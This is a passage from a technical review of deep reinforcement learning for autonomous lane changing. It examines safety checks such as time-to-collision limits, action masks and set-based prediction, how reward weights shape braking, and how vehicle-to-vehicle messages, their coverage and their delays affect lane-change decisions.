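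The penalties also affect decisions before the join. The expected loss, once discounted, lowers the value of earlier states, so an agent may learn to avoid dense platoon traffic. The outer-lane penalty may add to the problem, because a single half-second step with a TTC below one second loses 50 points, as much as failing the whole task. An agent that expects several such steps can lose fewer points by immediately joining in the wrong place. The outer-lane penalty cannot be the full explanation, because DQN and DDQN also did badly when the outer lane was nearly empty.

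The results could also be due to chance. Yin and colleagues do not report how much results varied over repeated training runs, and DQN results can vary a lot from one run to the next. PPO did well with the same reward, so the penalties did not make the task impossible, but they seem to have been harder for the two Q-learning methods to learn from.

The check may also hinder cars less on a road than it did in the experiment, where a blocked join ended the attempt. A real car could wait a few seconds and try again, so some of the abandoned joins would only be delayed.

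A two-second limit is more reasonable in this platoon lane than in ordinary traffic. If the ego vehicle pulls in 20 m ahead of a follower closing at 10 m/s, the follower has to brake at 2.5 m/s² if it reacts immediately. A human driver who takes one second to react has only 10 m left and must brake at 5 m/s², above the usual MOBIL limit of about 4 m/s². The follower in the platoon lane is always automated, so the experiment does not show how human drivers would cope with the joins the check allowed.

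### A mask, an arbiter and a gate

Yin and colleagues' check cancels a lane change after the network has chosen it. An action mask removes unsafe actions before the choice, so the agent takes the best remaining one:

$$a = \arg\max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a').$$

If moving left has a Q-value of 3.2, staying in its lane 2.9 and moving right 2.5, the agent normally moves left. If the mask removes that option, the agent stays in its lane and can try again at the next decision.

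The 2.5-second TTC limit in the 2026 platooning study by Mu and colleagues is such a mask. A central "merge arbiter" handles conflicts between two automated cars. At each decision, the cars choose in order from front to back, and the first to request a gap reserves it. A second car that requests the same gap must wait until the next decision, one second later. A third filter, the "worth gate", cancels lane changes that would neither help form a platoon nor meaningfully increase speed or space.

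The three learned policies had no collisions in 100 episodes at each penetration rate, compared with up to 2% for MOBIL. This is weak evidence for the value of learning, because MOBIL ran without the mask and the arbiter. Greedy, a second rule-based method, used both and is a better comparison, but Mu and colleagues give no separate collision rate for it.

The reported TTC does not resolve this either, because it covers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, and the baseline crashes were sideways conflicts. At 50% penetration, the lowest TTC was 4.6 seconds for the main learned policy, barely above MOBIL's 4.3 seconds. A better measure would have been the smallest gap and TTC in the target lane at the start of each lane change.

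At 50% penetration, the worth gate reduced lane changes under the main learned policy from 1.95 to 1.5 per automated car. The share of time these cars spent in platoons barely changed, from 88% without the gate to 89% with it. A car that makes fewer pointless lane changes has fewer chances to crash, so the gate may have contributed to safety even though it does not test for danger.

In mixed traffic, the arbiter can reserve a gap only among automated cars that communicate with it, so a human driver on the far side of the gap may move into it at the same moment as the automated car. The mask offers some protection, but only if the data already show that driver's movement.

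### What a TTC limit leaves out

A TTC limit permits any gap, however small, if the follower is not closing. Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, argue that a TTC threshold is therefore an arbitrary choice that gives no guarantee in the worst case. Their check asks whether the follower could still stop if the vehicle in front braked as hard as possible. For a follower at speed $v_F$ behind an ego vehicle at speed $v_E$, the gap must satisfy

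$$s \ge v_F r_F + \frac{v_F^2}{2d_F} - \frac{v_E^2}{2d_E} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $r_F$ is the follower's reaction time, $d_F$ and $d_E$ are the two vehicles' maximum decelerations, and $\varepsilon$ is the gap that should remain once both have stopped, typically 2 m. The car must also pass the same test with the new vehicle ahead.

The difference from a TTC limit is large. The following gaps assume a one-second reaction time and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for both vehicles.

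| Ego vehicle | Follower | Gap for a TTC of 2.5 s | Gap for sudden braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 30 m/s | 12.5 m | 55 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | no minimum | 32 m |
| 32 m/s | 30 m/s | no minimum | 22 m |

The larger gaps resemble those that MOBIL requires with ordinary settings, and they rule out many lane changes that drivers make every day in heavy traffic. In simulation, Shi and colleagues' car avoided crashes in both training and testing, while other published learning methods sometimes crashed. The car trained in light motorway traffic of 500 to 1,000 vehicles an hour, so gaps of 50 m were common. It is a separate question how many lane changes the rule would block at 2,000 vehicles an hour, and the answer matters for a car that has to reach an exit.

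The rule also depends on quantities the car can only estimate, such as the reaction time of the driver behind. If that driver takes two seconds to react instead of one, the required gap at 30 m/s grows by 30 m.

### The driver behind

A simulated lane change can avoid a collision only because the following driver brakes hard. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that braking part of the reward in *Autonomous lane-changing in ramp merge area based on deep reinforcement learning*. Their connected automated vehicle (CAV) drives in the outer lane of a two-lane motorway as another vehicle approaches from a ramp. A DDQN chooses whether the CAV stays in its lane and deals with the merging vehicle or moves to the inner lane, where traffic is faster.

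The basic reward covers the CAV's speed, lane changes and emergency braking. The extended reward adds the speed and emergency braking of the following vehicle. With the extended reward, the CAV braked in an emergency 15.8% less often than with the basic reward, and its average speed was almost the same (22.39 m/s compared with 22.34 m/s). It also tended to change lanes earlier, well before the ramp, and farther from the vehicle behind.

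Luo and colleagues then changed only the weights of the extended reward:

| Priority | Emergency braking | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The safety weights reduced the following vehicle's emergency braking by 46.6% and the CAV's by 16.4% compared with the efficiency weights. The following vehicle drove 4.0% faster, while the CAV drove less than 1% slower.

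Safety and speed did not conflict here because many of the extra lane changes were useless. With a high weight on speed, the CAV changed lanes often to go faster, but merging traffic kept it from gaining much, and the lane changes mainly disturbed the vehicles behind. A higher weight on braking removed these lane changes, which made traffic both safer and slightly faster.

This result depends on the situation. Near a busy ramp, a car may lose nothing by staying in its lane. A car that has to join a platoon or reach an exit needs a gap, and once caution has eliminated the useless lane changes, more caution starts to prevent useful ones. In Ye and colleagues' exit task, this lowered the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

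The study counts emergency braking but gives no collision rate, so it cannot show how many crashes the safety weights would prevent. Luo and colleagues do not specify how hard a vehicle must brake to count as an emergency, and the following vehicle uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which overreacts to close cut-ins. The relative change between two sets of weights is more reliable than the absolute number of events, because both policies were tested with the same driver model.

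The printed reward formula subtracts a braking penalty that is already negative, which would reward emergency braking. This is probably a misprint, since emergency braking became rarer, but anyone reproducing the study should check the signs.

The DDQN had 49.8% fewer emergency braking events than LC2013, but it also received information about the ramp vehicle that the LC2013 car did not have. Part of the reduction may come from this extra information.

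### Checks that cover every permitted movement

Predicting only one future for each neighbouring vehicle is risky because the vehicle may do something else. A set-based check instead calculates everywhere each one could go within certain limits, and allows a lane change only if the ego vehicle's path avoids all those places. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff tested this method with recorded motorway traffic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, building on lane-change work by Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (2018).

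At each decision, the check takes these steps:

1. It calculates the area that every nearby vehicle could occupy at each moment of the planning period, given its physical limits and the traffic rules.
2. It generates possible paths of up to 2.7 seconds for going straight, moving left and moving right.
3. It adds full braking to the end of each path and tests whether the car would still be safe.
4. It masks every action without a safe path. If none remains, an adaptive cruise control system with a formal safety proof takes over in the present lane.

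The car carries out the braking added in the third step only if it has to. This braking is meant to ensure that the car always has a way to avoid a collision, which ordinary Q-learning does not guarantee.

The researchers used drone recordings of German motorways, with scenes lasting about 12.5 seconds. In each scene, they replaced one vehicle with the ego vehicle, whose goal was to reach the replaced vehicle's final position. They chose PPO as the learning algorithm because it had reached the goal in 93.5% of cases in a preliminary test without the check, compared with 89.7% for DQN.

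Agents trained and tested without the check caused collisions in 0.8% to 1.3% of scenes and reached the goal in 95.0% to 97.1%. Agents trained and tested with it caused no collisions, but reached the goal in only 75.4% to 87.5% of scenes. These agents drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers they replaced, so their caution made them miss goals rather than drive slowly.

Yin and colleagues compare these success rates with their own higher ones, but the two tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. A driver in a 12.5-second scene has little time to wait for a second gap. The set-based check also accounts for everything a neighbouring vehicle might lawfully do, while a TTC check assumes constant speed. In dense traffic, the areas other vehicles could reach leave little free road, and Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is then more cautious than normal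 drivers.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that the ego vehicle causes no collision holds only if other drivers stay within the physical limits and traffic rules that the check assumes. If the limits are too narrow, a real vehicle can leave its predicted area and hit the ego vehicle, but limits that are too wide make the check block nearly every maneuver.

Krasowski and colleagues calculate the safe distance in their reward by assuming a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and maximum braking of 11.5 m/s². When both cars travel at 30 m/s, this gives a safe distance of 9.6 m, but a human follower who reacts in one second would need 30 m. The braking figure suits a good car on a dry road, and neither value would be prudent for a lane change in front of a tired driver in the rain.

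The check also requires correct data on every relevant vehicle, so a late or missing message can invalidate its result. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the prediction to road users who might be hidden from view. The guarantee then covers these road users too, but a car that treats every hidden area as possibly occupied has even less room to move.

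The zero collision count covers only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. Krasowski and colleagues excluded others, such as another car running into its rear, because the traffic was a recording and other vehicles could not react to the ego vehicle. That exclusion is fair to the agent, but it means that the experiment cannot measure how hard real followers would have had to brake after a lane change.

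Computing time is a practical obstacle. A training step took 5.46 seconds with the check and 0.112 seconds without it, or about 49 times as long. Agents with the check needed a third as many steps, so their training took about 16 times as long overall. A car that makes a decision about every half second would need a much faster version.

### How an agent comes to rely on a check

Krasowski and colleagues also removed the check from agents trained with it and added it to agents trained without it. The ranges cover two types of neural network.

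| Training | Test | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | Without the check | 0.8–1.3% | 95.0–97.1% |
| Without the check | With the check | 0% | about 87% |
| With the check | With the check | 0% | 75.4–87.5% |
| With the check | Without the check | 23–27% | far lower than after training without it |

When the check was removed, agents trained with it crashed about 20 times as often as agents trained without one. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the agents trained with the check had not experienced dangerous situations or the resulting penalties during training, so they had not learned to handle such situations.

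The same thing can happen in a Q-network. Suppose moving left into a large gap is worth 80 and keeping the lane is worth 60. The network has trained on many large gaps and estimates that moving into a slightly smaller one is worth 75. If the smaller gap is dangerous, the mask blocks the lane change every time, so no crash enters the replay buffer and nothing corrects the estimate. Without the mask, the car moves left because 75 is higher than 60.

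Replacing an action after the network has chosen it can cause a different error. Suppose the network chooses to move left and the check keeps the car in its lane. If the algorithm stores this experience under "move left", the network learns that choosing a dangerous move harmlessly keeps the car in its lane. Storing it under "keep lane" avoids that error, but then the network learns nothing about the blocked move.

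An agent's reliance on the check matters only if the check sometimes fails. Suppose the check is unavailable in 1% of scenes, for reasons unrelated to the traffic. An agent that crashes in 25% of unchecked scenes would then crash in 0.25% of all scenes, and one that crashes in 1% of unchecked scenes would crash in 0.01%. The second agent gives the car useful protection when the check is unavailable, while the first depends almost entirely on the check.

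The experiment suggests that an agent trained in a simulator should be allowed to crash during training, with the check added afterwards. Agents trained this way reached the goal about as often as the best agent trained behind the check, and had no collisions once the check was added. Yin and colleagues also used a check, and their results suggest the same. The method does not work on a real road, where the check has to be active from the start of training.

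Adding a check after training can still make an agent too cautious. In the experiment by Kalweit and colleagues described earlier, ordinary Q-learning with such a check kept the car in its initial lane in every run. The outcome probably depends on how often the check blocks the trained agent's preferred action. If this is rare, as in the platoon experiment, the car makes only a few fewer lane changes, but if it happens at almost every decision, the car hardly changes lanes.

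Another remedy is to penalise blocked actions during training. *DRNet* (Xu, Chen and Wang, 2024) masks dangerous actions, and whenever the network's highest Q-value belongs to a blocked action, the algorithm also stores that action with a reward of −1. The network can then learn to avoid it without a crash. Because the penalty is the same for a gap one metre too short as for a certain collision, the agent learns which actions are blocked but little about how dangerous each one is.

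Xu and colleagues compared their agent with a version that had no mask, but their main measure multiplies speed by the share of collision-free episodes and divides by the number of lane changes, so an agent can score well by changing lanes less. Testing whether the stored penalties keep the agent from relying on the mask would require switching off the mask after training and counting the crashes, as Krasowski and colleagues did.

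## Simulation experiments on what vehicle messages add

A safety check can protect the ego vehicle only from cars it has data on. In most experiments so far, the simulator supplied exact data on every relevant neighbour, so messages from other vehicles could add little. To measure what messages add, researchers have to run the same agent with and without them or vary how many vehicles send them, and few lane-change studies do either.

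### Seeing farther, seeing hidden cars and coordinating

Messages can help with a lane change in three ways. They can extend the ego vehicle's view along the road, so it can leave a lane before reaching a queue. They can reveal a nearby car that a truck hides from the ego vehicle's sensors. They can also let automated cars coordinate so that two don't move into the same gap.

The evidence on hidden cars is the most limited, because lane-change simulations usually define what a car can sense by distance alone, so a truck never hides the car behind it. *CoSel* (2026) provides some evidence from outside Q-learning by testing the same driving planner with and without detections from roadside sensors. In a masked stress test, the detections reduced the number of scenarios with a collision from 51 to 19. In the main test, they also reduced the number of routes on which the car got stuck or ran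 out of time from 28 to 18.

*FORESEE* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) simulated drivers who follow the MOBIL lane-change model, without messages to help them see farther ahead, on a motorway with three lanes in each direction. Lowering the incentive threshold from 0.2 to 0.03 m/s² produced more lane changes, but drivers got no closer to their desired speeds, and many soon returned to their old lane. When an obstacle blocked the right lane, drivers began looking for a gap only once they reached the obstacle or its queue, which was often too late.

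FORESEE is a rule that uses messages to estimate the speed of each lane ahead and sorts cars into lanes by desired speed. It raised average speed and reduced lane changes. However, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues changed both the information available to cars and the decision rule, so the messages alone may not explain the gain.

### Feeding a varying number of cars into a network

An ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length, but the number of cars in radio range keeps changing. The simplest solution is a fixed number of slots, such as one for each of the six nearest vehicles. If eight are in range, the input leaves out two of them, and if four are in range, two slots need placeholder values. A car can also move to a different slot when it overtakes, so the input changes abruptly even though the traffic has barely changed.

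Mu and colleagues use a grid map instead of slots. They divide three lanes, from 40 m behind the ego vehicle to 80 m ahead, into 72 cells of 5 m, and describe each cell with six numbers. They also trained a version with six slots. The grid version learned faster, reaching a platoon rate of 0.65 (65% of the automated cars in platoons) after about 100 training episodes, while the slot version needed about 900. Both ended up at about 0.74.

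Deep Sets, which Huegle and colleagues combined with Q-learning in 2019, handles any number of cars without a grid. A small network $\varphi$ turns the data $x_i$ on each car into a list of features, and the method adds the lists together:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(x_i).$$

The result has the same length for 5 cars as for 50, and it doesn't depend on the order of the cars. But its values tend to grow with the number of cars, and a car 250 m away counts as much as one 30 m away.

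Dong and colleagues corrected both problems in 2020 by giving each car a weight that falls with its distance $d_i$:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\varphi(x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{1/d_i}{\sum_j 1/d_j}.$$

The weights add up to 1. For cars at 60, 120 and 240 m, they are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. (The formula as printed uses the symbol for relative lane instead of distance. That would mean dividing by zero for any car in the ego vehicle's own lane, so it must be a misprint.)

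A weighted average produces the same features for ten identical cars at the same distance as for one, so the network cannot use this part of its input to distinguish a queue from a single slow car. Designers can fix this by adding the number of cars as a separate input, as Mu and colleagues do for distant connected vehicles.

A graph network also records which vehicles are linked. Each vehicle is a node, and one layer of the network updates the features $h_i$ of node $i$ by combining them with those of the linked nodes:

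$$z_i = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{j} \frac{h_j W}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}} + b\right).$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $d_i$ is the number of links of node $i$, including one to itself. The sum covers node $i$ and every node linked to it. Dividing by the number of links keeps the features from growing as more cars join, much as the distance weights do.

### A test on a ring road

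Dong and colleagues tested their distance weights with a single CAV on a four-lane, 500 m ring, among 20, 30, 40 or 50 human-driven cars. The simulated human drivers had top speeds between 15 and 30 m/s, accelerated with some random noise, and followed the LC2013 rules for changing lanes. The CAV could go up to 50 m/s, so it usually had a slower car to overtake.

A double DQN chose whether to move left, keep its lane or move right. It received the CAV's own state, the average distance and speed of the cars within sensor range in each of three lanes, and the combined features of cars beyond sensor range but within radio range. The reward combined speed and progress around the ring with penalties for collisions and lane changes. The team trained the network with 50 human-driven cars and tested each method for ten episodes at each density. The table shows the average total reward.

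| Human-driven cars | No lane changes | LC2013 | Unweighted sum | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,190 | 1,570 | 1,511 | 1,560 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,104 | 1,072 | 1,182 |
| 40 | 828 | 801 | 915 | 1,040 |
| 50 | 795 | 811 | 822 | 903 |

With 40 cars, the distance-weighted network scored 125 points more than the unweighted one, nearly five times the standard error of the difference. With 20 cars, the rules scored 11 points more than the weighted network, but both scores varied so much between episodes that this difference could easily be due to chance. The ten episodes show how scores vary with traffic, but not how they vary between training runs.

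The total reward does not show the number of collisions. A method can also lose points by changing lanes without gaining much speed. This may be why, with 40 other cars on the ring, LC2013 scored lower than a car that never changed lanes.

Both networks in this comparison received the same messages, so the weighted network's better performance shows the value of weighting them by distance. The evidence on the value of the messages themselves comes from another test, in which Dong and colleagues varied the trained network's radio range.

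### Is 270 m the useful range?

As the radio range grew, the reward rose steeply at first and then levelled off. Dong and colleagues fitted a trendline to the results and measured its slope at 100 m. They defined the optimal range as the point where the slope had fallen to a tenth of that value. This range was about 270 m at all four densities.

This figure depends on the one-tenth cutoff. If the reward approaches its ceiling exponentially, a cutoff of one fifth would give about 220 m, and a cutoff of one twentieth about 320 m.

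The short ring probably also contributed to the leveling off of the reward. A car 270 m ahead on a 500 m ring is also 230 m behind, so extending the range past 250 m adds only cars that are nearer from behind than from ahead, and extending it past 500 m adds none. The reward therefore had to level off within 500 m, even if messages from farther away would be useful on an open road. The experiment could not include a lane closure 1 km ahead, for example.

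The result was identical at all four densities, which also suggests that it came from the ring or the method of analysis. The ring had about 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane with 20 human-driven cars, and about 25 with 50. If the useful range depended on receiving messages from a certain number of cars, it should have been much shorter in dense traffic.

Another problem is that Dong and colleagues divide every input distance by the radio range, including distances from the CAV's own sensors. A car 20 m ahead therefore appears as 0.2 with a 100 m range, but as 0.08 with a 250 m range. The network was not retrained for each range, so a poor score at short range may partly reflect unfamiliar input scaling instead of missing information. The experiment supports the general finding that extra range helps less and less, but the 270 m figure is not reliable enough to use in designing radios.

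### When distant cars drown out near ones

When Dong and colleagues repeated the range test with the unweighted sum, a longer range no longer improved the reward at any density. They explain that the features from distant cars grew so large that they overwhelmed the information about nearby lanes, which caused a sharp increase in crashes. They give no crash counts.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an occupied left lane lowers the value of moving left by 2 points relative to keeping the lane, and each distant car in the sum raises it by 0.1. With five distant cars, moving left is worth 1.5 points less than keeping the lane, so the ego vehicle stays in its lane. With 40 distant cars, moving left is worth 2 points more, so the ego vehicle moves into the occupied lane.

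The same failure could develop on real roads without any change to the car. If engineers trained a network when few vehicles had radios, the sum would grow as more vehicles got them, until the network received numbers far outside its training data. Distance weights or a simple average prevent this. A safety check based on the car's own sensors would also help, since distant messages would not affect it.

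### Shared rewards

When several CAVs learn together, designers often give them a shared reward, so that each learns from the result for the whole group. Suppose 12 CAVs share the average of their individual rewards, and one of them can make a lane change that lowers its own reward by 1 point but raises the rewards of three others by 1 point each. If the car were trained only on its own reward, it would learn not to make the change. The shared reward rises by $(3-1)/12 \approx 0.17$, so it learns to make the change.

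The drawback is that a shared reward doesn't show which car earned it. Mu and colleagues address this with QMIX, a method that trains one Q-value per car and combines them into a team value $Q_{\text{total}}$ under the condition

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{total}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every car } i.$$

Raising one car's Q-value can then never lower the team's value, so each car can pick its own best action and the team still gets the best combination. The cars need shared data only during training. On the road, they can coordinate without negotiating, although a car may still need messages to know where the others are.

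This kind of cooperation depends heavily on the reward. In tests at 50% penetration without the worth gate, Mu and colleagues removed both rewards for platooning but kept the messages the same. The share of time that CAVs spent in platoons fell from 88% to 73%, and lane changes rose from about two per car to about five.

### Graph, roadside and mixed Q-learning

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A DRL-based Multiagent Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Networks*, combined a shared reward with a graph network. Their 500 m road had three lanes and exits at 200 m and 400 m. Every CAV had to take one of these exits, and the shared reward penalised CAVs bound for the second exit if they occupied the exit lane before the first exit. The graph linked all CAVs to each other and linked each CAV to the nearby human-driven cars it sensed itself.

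In ten test episodes at each of five traffic levels, the graph Q-network had a higher average reward than a network that read the same cars as a sequence. In the densest traffic, the graph network averaged 4,152, against 827 for the sequence network. At the next-densest level the averages were 2,595 and 2,401, a difference well within random variation. Reading the cars as a sequence is a disadvantage because the order in which a computer lists them has no meaning on the road.

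LC2013 scored between about −6,800 and −10,000, although all its vehicles reached their exits. CAVs bound for the second exit blocked the exit lane, so those bound for the first had to wait. The large gap in reward therefore reflects delay, and the study includes no collision counts.

The graph also passed on less information than its links suggest. The published network has one layer, which combines only directly linked nodes. The ego vehicle therefore receives the position and speed of a distant CAV, but not those of the human-driven cars around it. The network would need a second layer to use the distant CAV as a remote sensor.

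*LCS-TF* (Das and Won, 2023) instead used a roadside unit, which sent each automated car the average speed and density of every lane on a 3 km stretch. A multi-agent DQN combined these with data on vehicles within 100 m. Das and Won compared the system with NP-MARL, which doesn't use V2X, and LSC-MARL, an earlier method that does.

Across all penetration rates, LCS-TF's average speed was 5.3% higher than NP-MARL's and 13.2% higher than LSC-MARL's. NP-MARL, which had no V2X, was therefore about 7% faster than LSC-MARL, an older method that had it, so V2X messages alone do not explain the ranking. The three methods also had different rewards, and LCS-TF's input included a "driver imperfection" value for each neighbour, a simulator setting that no sensor or standard message could supply.

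In *Mix Q-learning for Lane Changing*, Bi, He and Sun (2024) provide a better test of coordination by removing it from their own method. Each automated car ranks five actions with its own Q-network. Cars in urgent situations take their top-ranked action. The others submit several high-ranked actions to a global Q-network, which receives the observations of all the automated cars and picks the best combination. Three cars with five actions each have at most $5^3 = 125$ combinations, but ten cars could have almost ten million.

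Bi and colleagues ran tests with three automated and 15 human-driven cars. Each episode ended at a collision or after 40 seconds, so they measured safety by the average episode length. The last column below gives a rough collision rate calculated from that average, assuming the risk is constant throughout the episode.

| Version | Average length | Episodes with a collision (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
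| Full method | 35.1 s | 24% |
| No prediction of other drivers' intentions | 29.7 s | 47% |
| No global decision | 26.8 s | 58% |
| Global decision for every car, without priorities | 21.0 s | 77% |

Removing the global decision more than doubled the estimated collision rate and raised average speed by only about 2%. But giving the global network full control was worse than having no coordination because, according to Bi and colleagues, the network did not account for the circumstances of individual cars.

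Even the full method was far from safe. An average of 35.1 seconds means that at least 12% of the episodes ended early. The method also needs a fast two-way link between every automated car and a central computer, which the simulation assumed.

Two studies outside lane changing support choosing actions jointly. In one, *CoSafe* (2026), automated cars shared their perception of the scene but chose their manoeuvres independently. They made incompatible choices, and collisions rose to nearly four times the level of the original driving system.

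*SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) let CAVs exchange their intentions at an intersection, and more vehicles failed to get through without this exchange. Human drivers do not broadcast their intentions, so the system had to predict them, and better messages between CAVs cannot replace these predictions in mixed traffic. When 65% of the human drivers were hesitant, removing the predictions raised the collision rate from 0.09% to 0.34%.

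### Results at different penetration rates

Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PALCAS*, compared the same type of agent with and without sharing between roadside units, with automated cars making up 5% to 60% of traffic. Their simulated five-lane road was 2.4 km long and had three sections, each with an entrance, an exit and a roadside unit that controlled the automated cars with a parametrised DQN. In the full system, the roadside units exchanged traffic data and regularly averaged their network weights, while in the comparison system each unit learned alone.

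| Automated cars | Collided, with sharing | Collided, without | Reached their exit, with sharing | Reached their exit, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 83% | 80% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 89% | 76% |
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 90% | 59% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 94% | 44% |

With 5% automated cars, the results varied too much to show whether sharing messages affected collisions. With 60%, sharing clearly reduced collisions and more than doubled the share of cars that reached their exit. Without sharing, adding automated cars worsened the results, probably because more cars followed policies that didn't account for the next section of road.

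The experiment cannot separate the effects of the traffic data and the shared network weights, because the comparison system had neither. Results from a third system, in which one controller observed the whole road, suggest that information alone is not enough. At 60%, its collision rate was 3.1%, but only 40% of its cars reached their exit. The reward affected safety more than sharing did. Without the part that makes a car move over as its exit approaches, the collision rate at 60% was 26%.

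Even the best result in the table is poor by the standards of real traffic. If 2.5% of cars crash on a 2.4 km road, there is at least one crash for every 98 km driven.

LCS-TF's gain over NP-MARL, which does not use V2X, also grew with the share of automated cars. Its average speed was 0.9% higher than NP-MARL's when 10% of cars were automated and 14.6% higher at 60%. Over this range, LCS-TF's collision rate fell by 62.5%, compared with 38.9% for NP-MARL. Part of LCS-TF's fall would occur without any messages, as NP-MARL's improvement shows, because more automated cars mean fewer simulated human drivers.

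Mu and colleagues found larger relative gains in their platooning experiment when automated cars were rare. They compared the share of CAVs travelling in platoons under the main learned policy, the rule-based Greedy method and MOBIL.

| CAVs | Learned policy | Greedy | MOBIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 35% | 28% | 10% |
| 37.5% | 81% | 69% | 52% |
| 50% | 89% | 79% | 70% |

In this experiment, messages gave the agent information about CAVs 80 to 300 m ahead and let a CAV follow another with a time gap of 1 second instead of 1.5. The shorter gap accounts for much of the increase in road capacity at higher penetration rates, but it is unrelated to lane choice. Mu and colleagues did not test the policy without the information about distant CAVs, so the contribution of that information is unknown. At 12.5% penetration, each of the three CAVs could receive messages from at most two others.

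*Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) found that changing lanes to follow connected cars helped most when a small share of cars were connected. When that share was above 60%, the additional lane changes could disturb traffic and cancel some of the benefit.

### How many neighbours a car can hear

If each of the four neighbours in a lane change transmits with probability $p$, independently of the others, the ego vehicle hears all four with probability

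$$P(\text{all four}) = p^4.$$

| Connected vehicles | Follower in target lane heard | Both target-lane neighbours heard | All four heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 75% | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

For the ego vehicle to receive messages from all four neighbours 95% of the time, almost 99% of cars would need to be connected, far more than have radios today. A lane-changing car therefore cannot rely on messages alone for data in mixed traffic.

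A car's own sensors greatly reduce the information it needs from messages. If they detect three of the four neighbours and a truck hides the follower in the target lane, the car needs a message only from that follower. It receives one with probability $p$, the penetration rate, so the benefit grows in proportion to $p$, and even a penetration rate of 10% helps somewhat.

Collective perception messages also cover cars without radios. If three other vehicles can see the hidden follower and each is connected with probability $p$, the ego vehicle learns about the follower with probability

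$$1-(1-p)^4.$$

This is 34% instead of 10% when one vehicle in ten is connected, and 94% instead of 50% when half are. The calculation assumes that every connected vehicle sends such messages and that all of them arrive.

Several of the experiments assume the coverage problem away. In the ring-road study, every car within radio range supplied its position and speed, so connectivity was 100% even though only one car was automated. Ibork and colleagues also assume that human-driven cars are connected, and their rates of 5% to 60% refer only to automation. Das and Won give the roadside unit complete averages for every lane, although only the automated cars have V2X. The graph Q-network, mixed Q-learning and platooning studies are more realistic in this respect, because their human-driven cars do not transmit and appear in the data only if an automated car senses them.

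An agent that trains with every car transmitting can learn that silence means an empty lane. Suppose 30% of the places that the ego vehicle's sensors cannot see contain a car. If every car transmits, a place without a message is certainly empty. If half of them do, the probability that a silent place contains a car is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 18\%.$$

At a penetration rate of 10%, it is about 28%, so the absence of messages gives almost no information. The agent receives the same input in all three cases. Designers could mark unobserved areas separately from empty ones and make a random share of cars silent in each training episode. Mu and colleagues already vary the share of CAVs between episodes, from 17% to 33%, but they do not hide any car within range of the on-board sensors.

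## Tests with late, lost and false messages

Even if every car had a radio, the ego vehicle could miss a neighbour because a message arrived late or got lost. It could also receive a false message. The most detailed tests of late and lost messages were on intersections and motorway ramps, and none used a DQN, so applying their results to lane changes by a DQN takes some inference.

### How an old message leads to a wrong lane change

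Suppose the ego vehicle is stuck behind a truck at 20 m/s and wants to move left. A car in the left lane is approaching from behind at 30 m/s. Its last message put it 30 m back, and nothing more arrives for one second. The car is now 20 m back, and the error spreads as follows:

1. The receiver has nothing newer, so it keeps the stored gap of 30 m.
2. The Q-network gets 30 m as its input. With the true gap of 20 m, it would value moving left at 1.9 and keeping the lane at 2.4. With 30 m, it values moving left at 2.6, so it chooses to move left.
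3. The safety check calculates the time to collision (TTC) from the same stored gap. The result is 3 seconds, above a limit of 2.5 seconds, so the check allows the lane change. The true TTC is 2 seconds.

At this gap and closing speed, a driver behind who takes one second to react has to brake at 5 m/s², as calculated earlier. The stored gap implied only 2.5 m/s².

For a closing speed $\Delta v$ and a message of age $\tau$, the gap error is

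$$e = \Delta v\,\tau.$$

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the 2.5-second limit requires a gap of 25 m. A message delay of 180 ms makes the gap look 1.8 m longer than it is, so the check wrongly passes true gaps between 23.2 and 25 m. After one second without messages, the error grows to 10 m, and the check wrongly passes true gaps between 15 and 25 m.

The error is larger if the software subtracts the follower's old position from the ego vehicle's current one. The gap then looks too large by the distance the follower has travelled since the message, which at 30 m/s is 5.4 m after 180 ms and 30 m after one second. For a vehicle ahead, the same mistake makes the gap look too small, so the car becomes too cautious.

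If the message has a timestamp, the receiver can correct the gap by subtracting $\Delta v\,\tau$, the closing speed times the message's age. The remaining error comes from any change in speed since the message was sent, and is $\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2$ for a follower accelerating at $a$. The table assumes a closing speed of 10 m/s when the message was sent.

| Age of message | Error without correction, steady speed | Error after correction, follower accelerating at 2 m/s² |
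|---|---|---|
| 0.18 s | 1.8 m | 0.03 m |
| 1 s | 10 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 4 m |

A check that predicts the neighbours' paths has the same weakness if its starting positions are old. Wang and colleagues added such a check to their DQN, and *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same kind. In the example above, if the data are one second old, the follower's predicted path starts 10 m too far back. A check protects against this fault only if it has a separate source of data, such as the car's own radar, or accounts for the message's age.

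### How losses turn into silence

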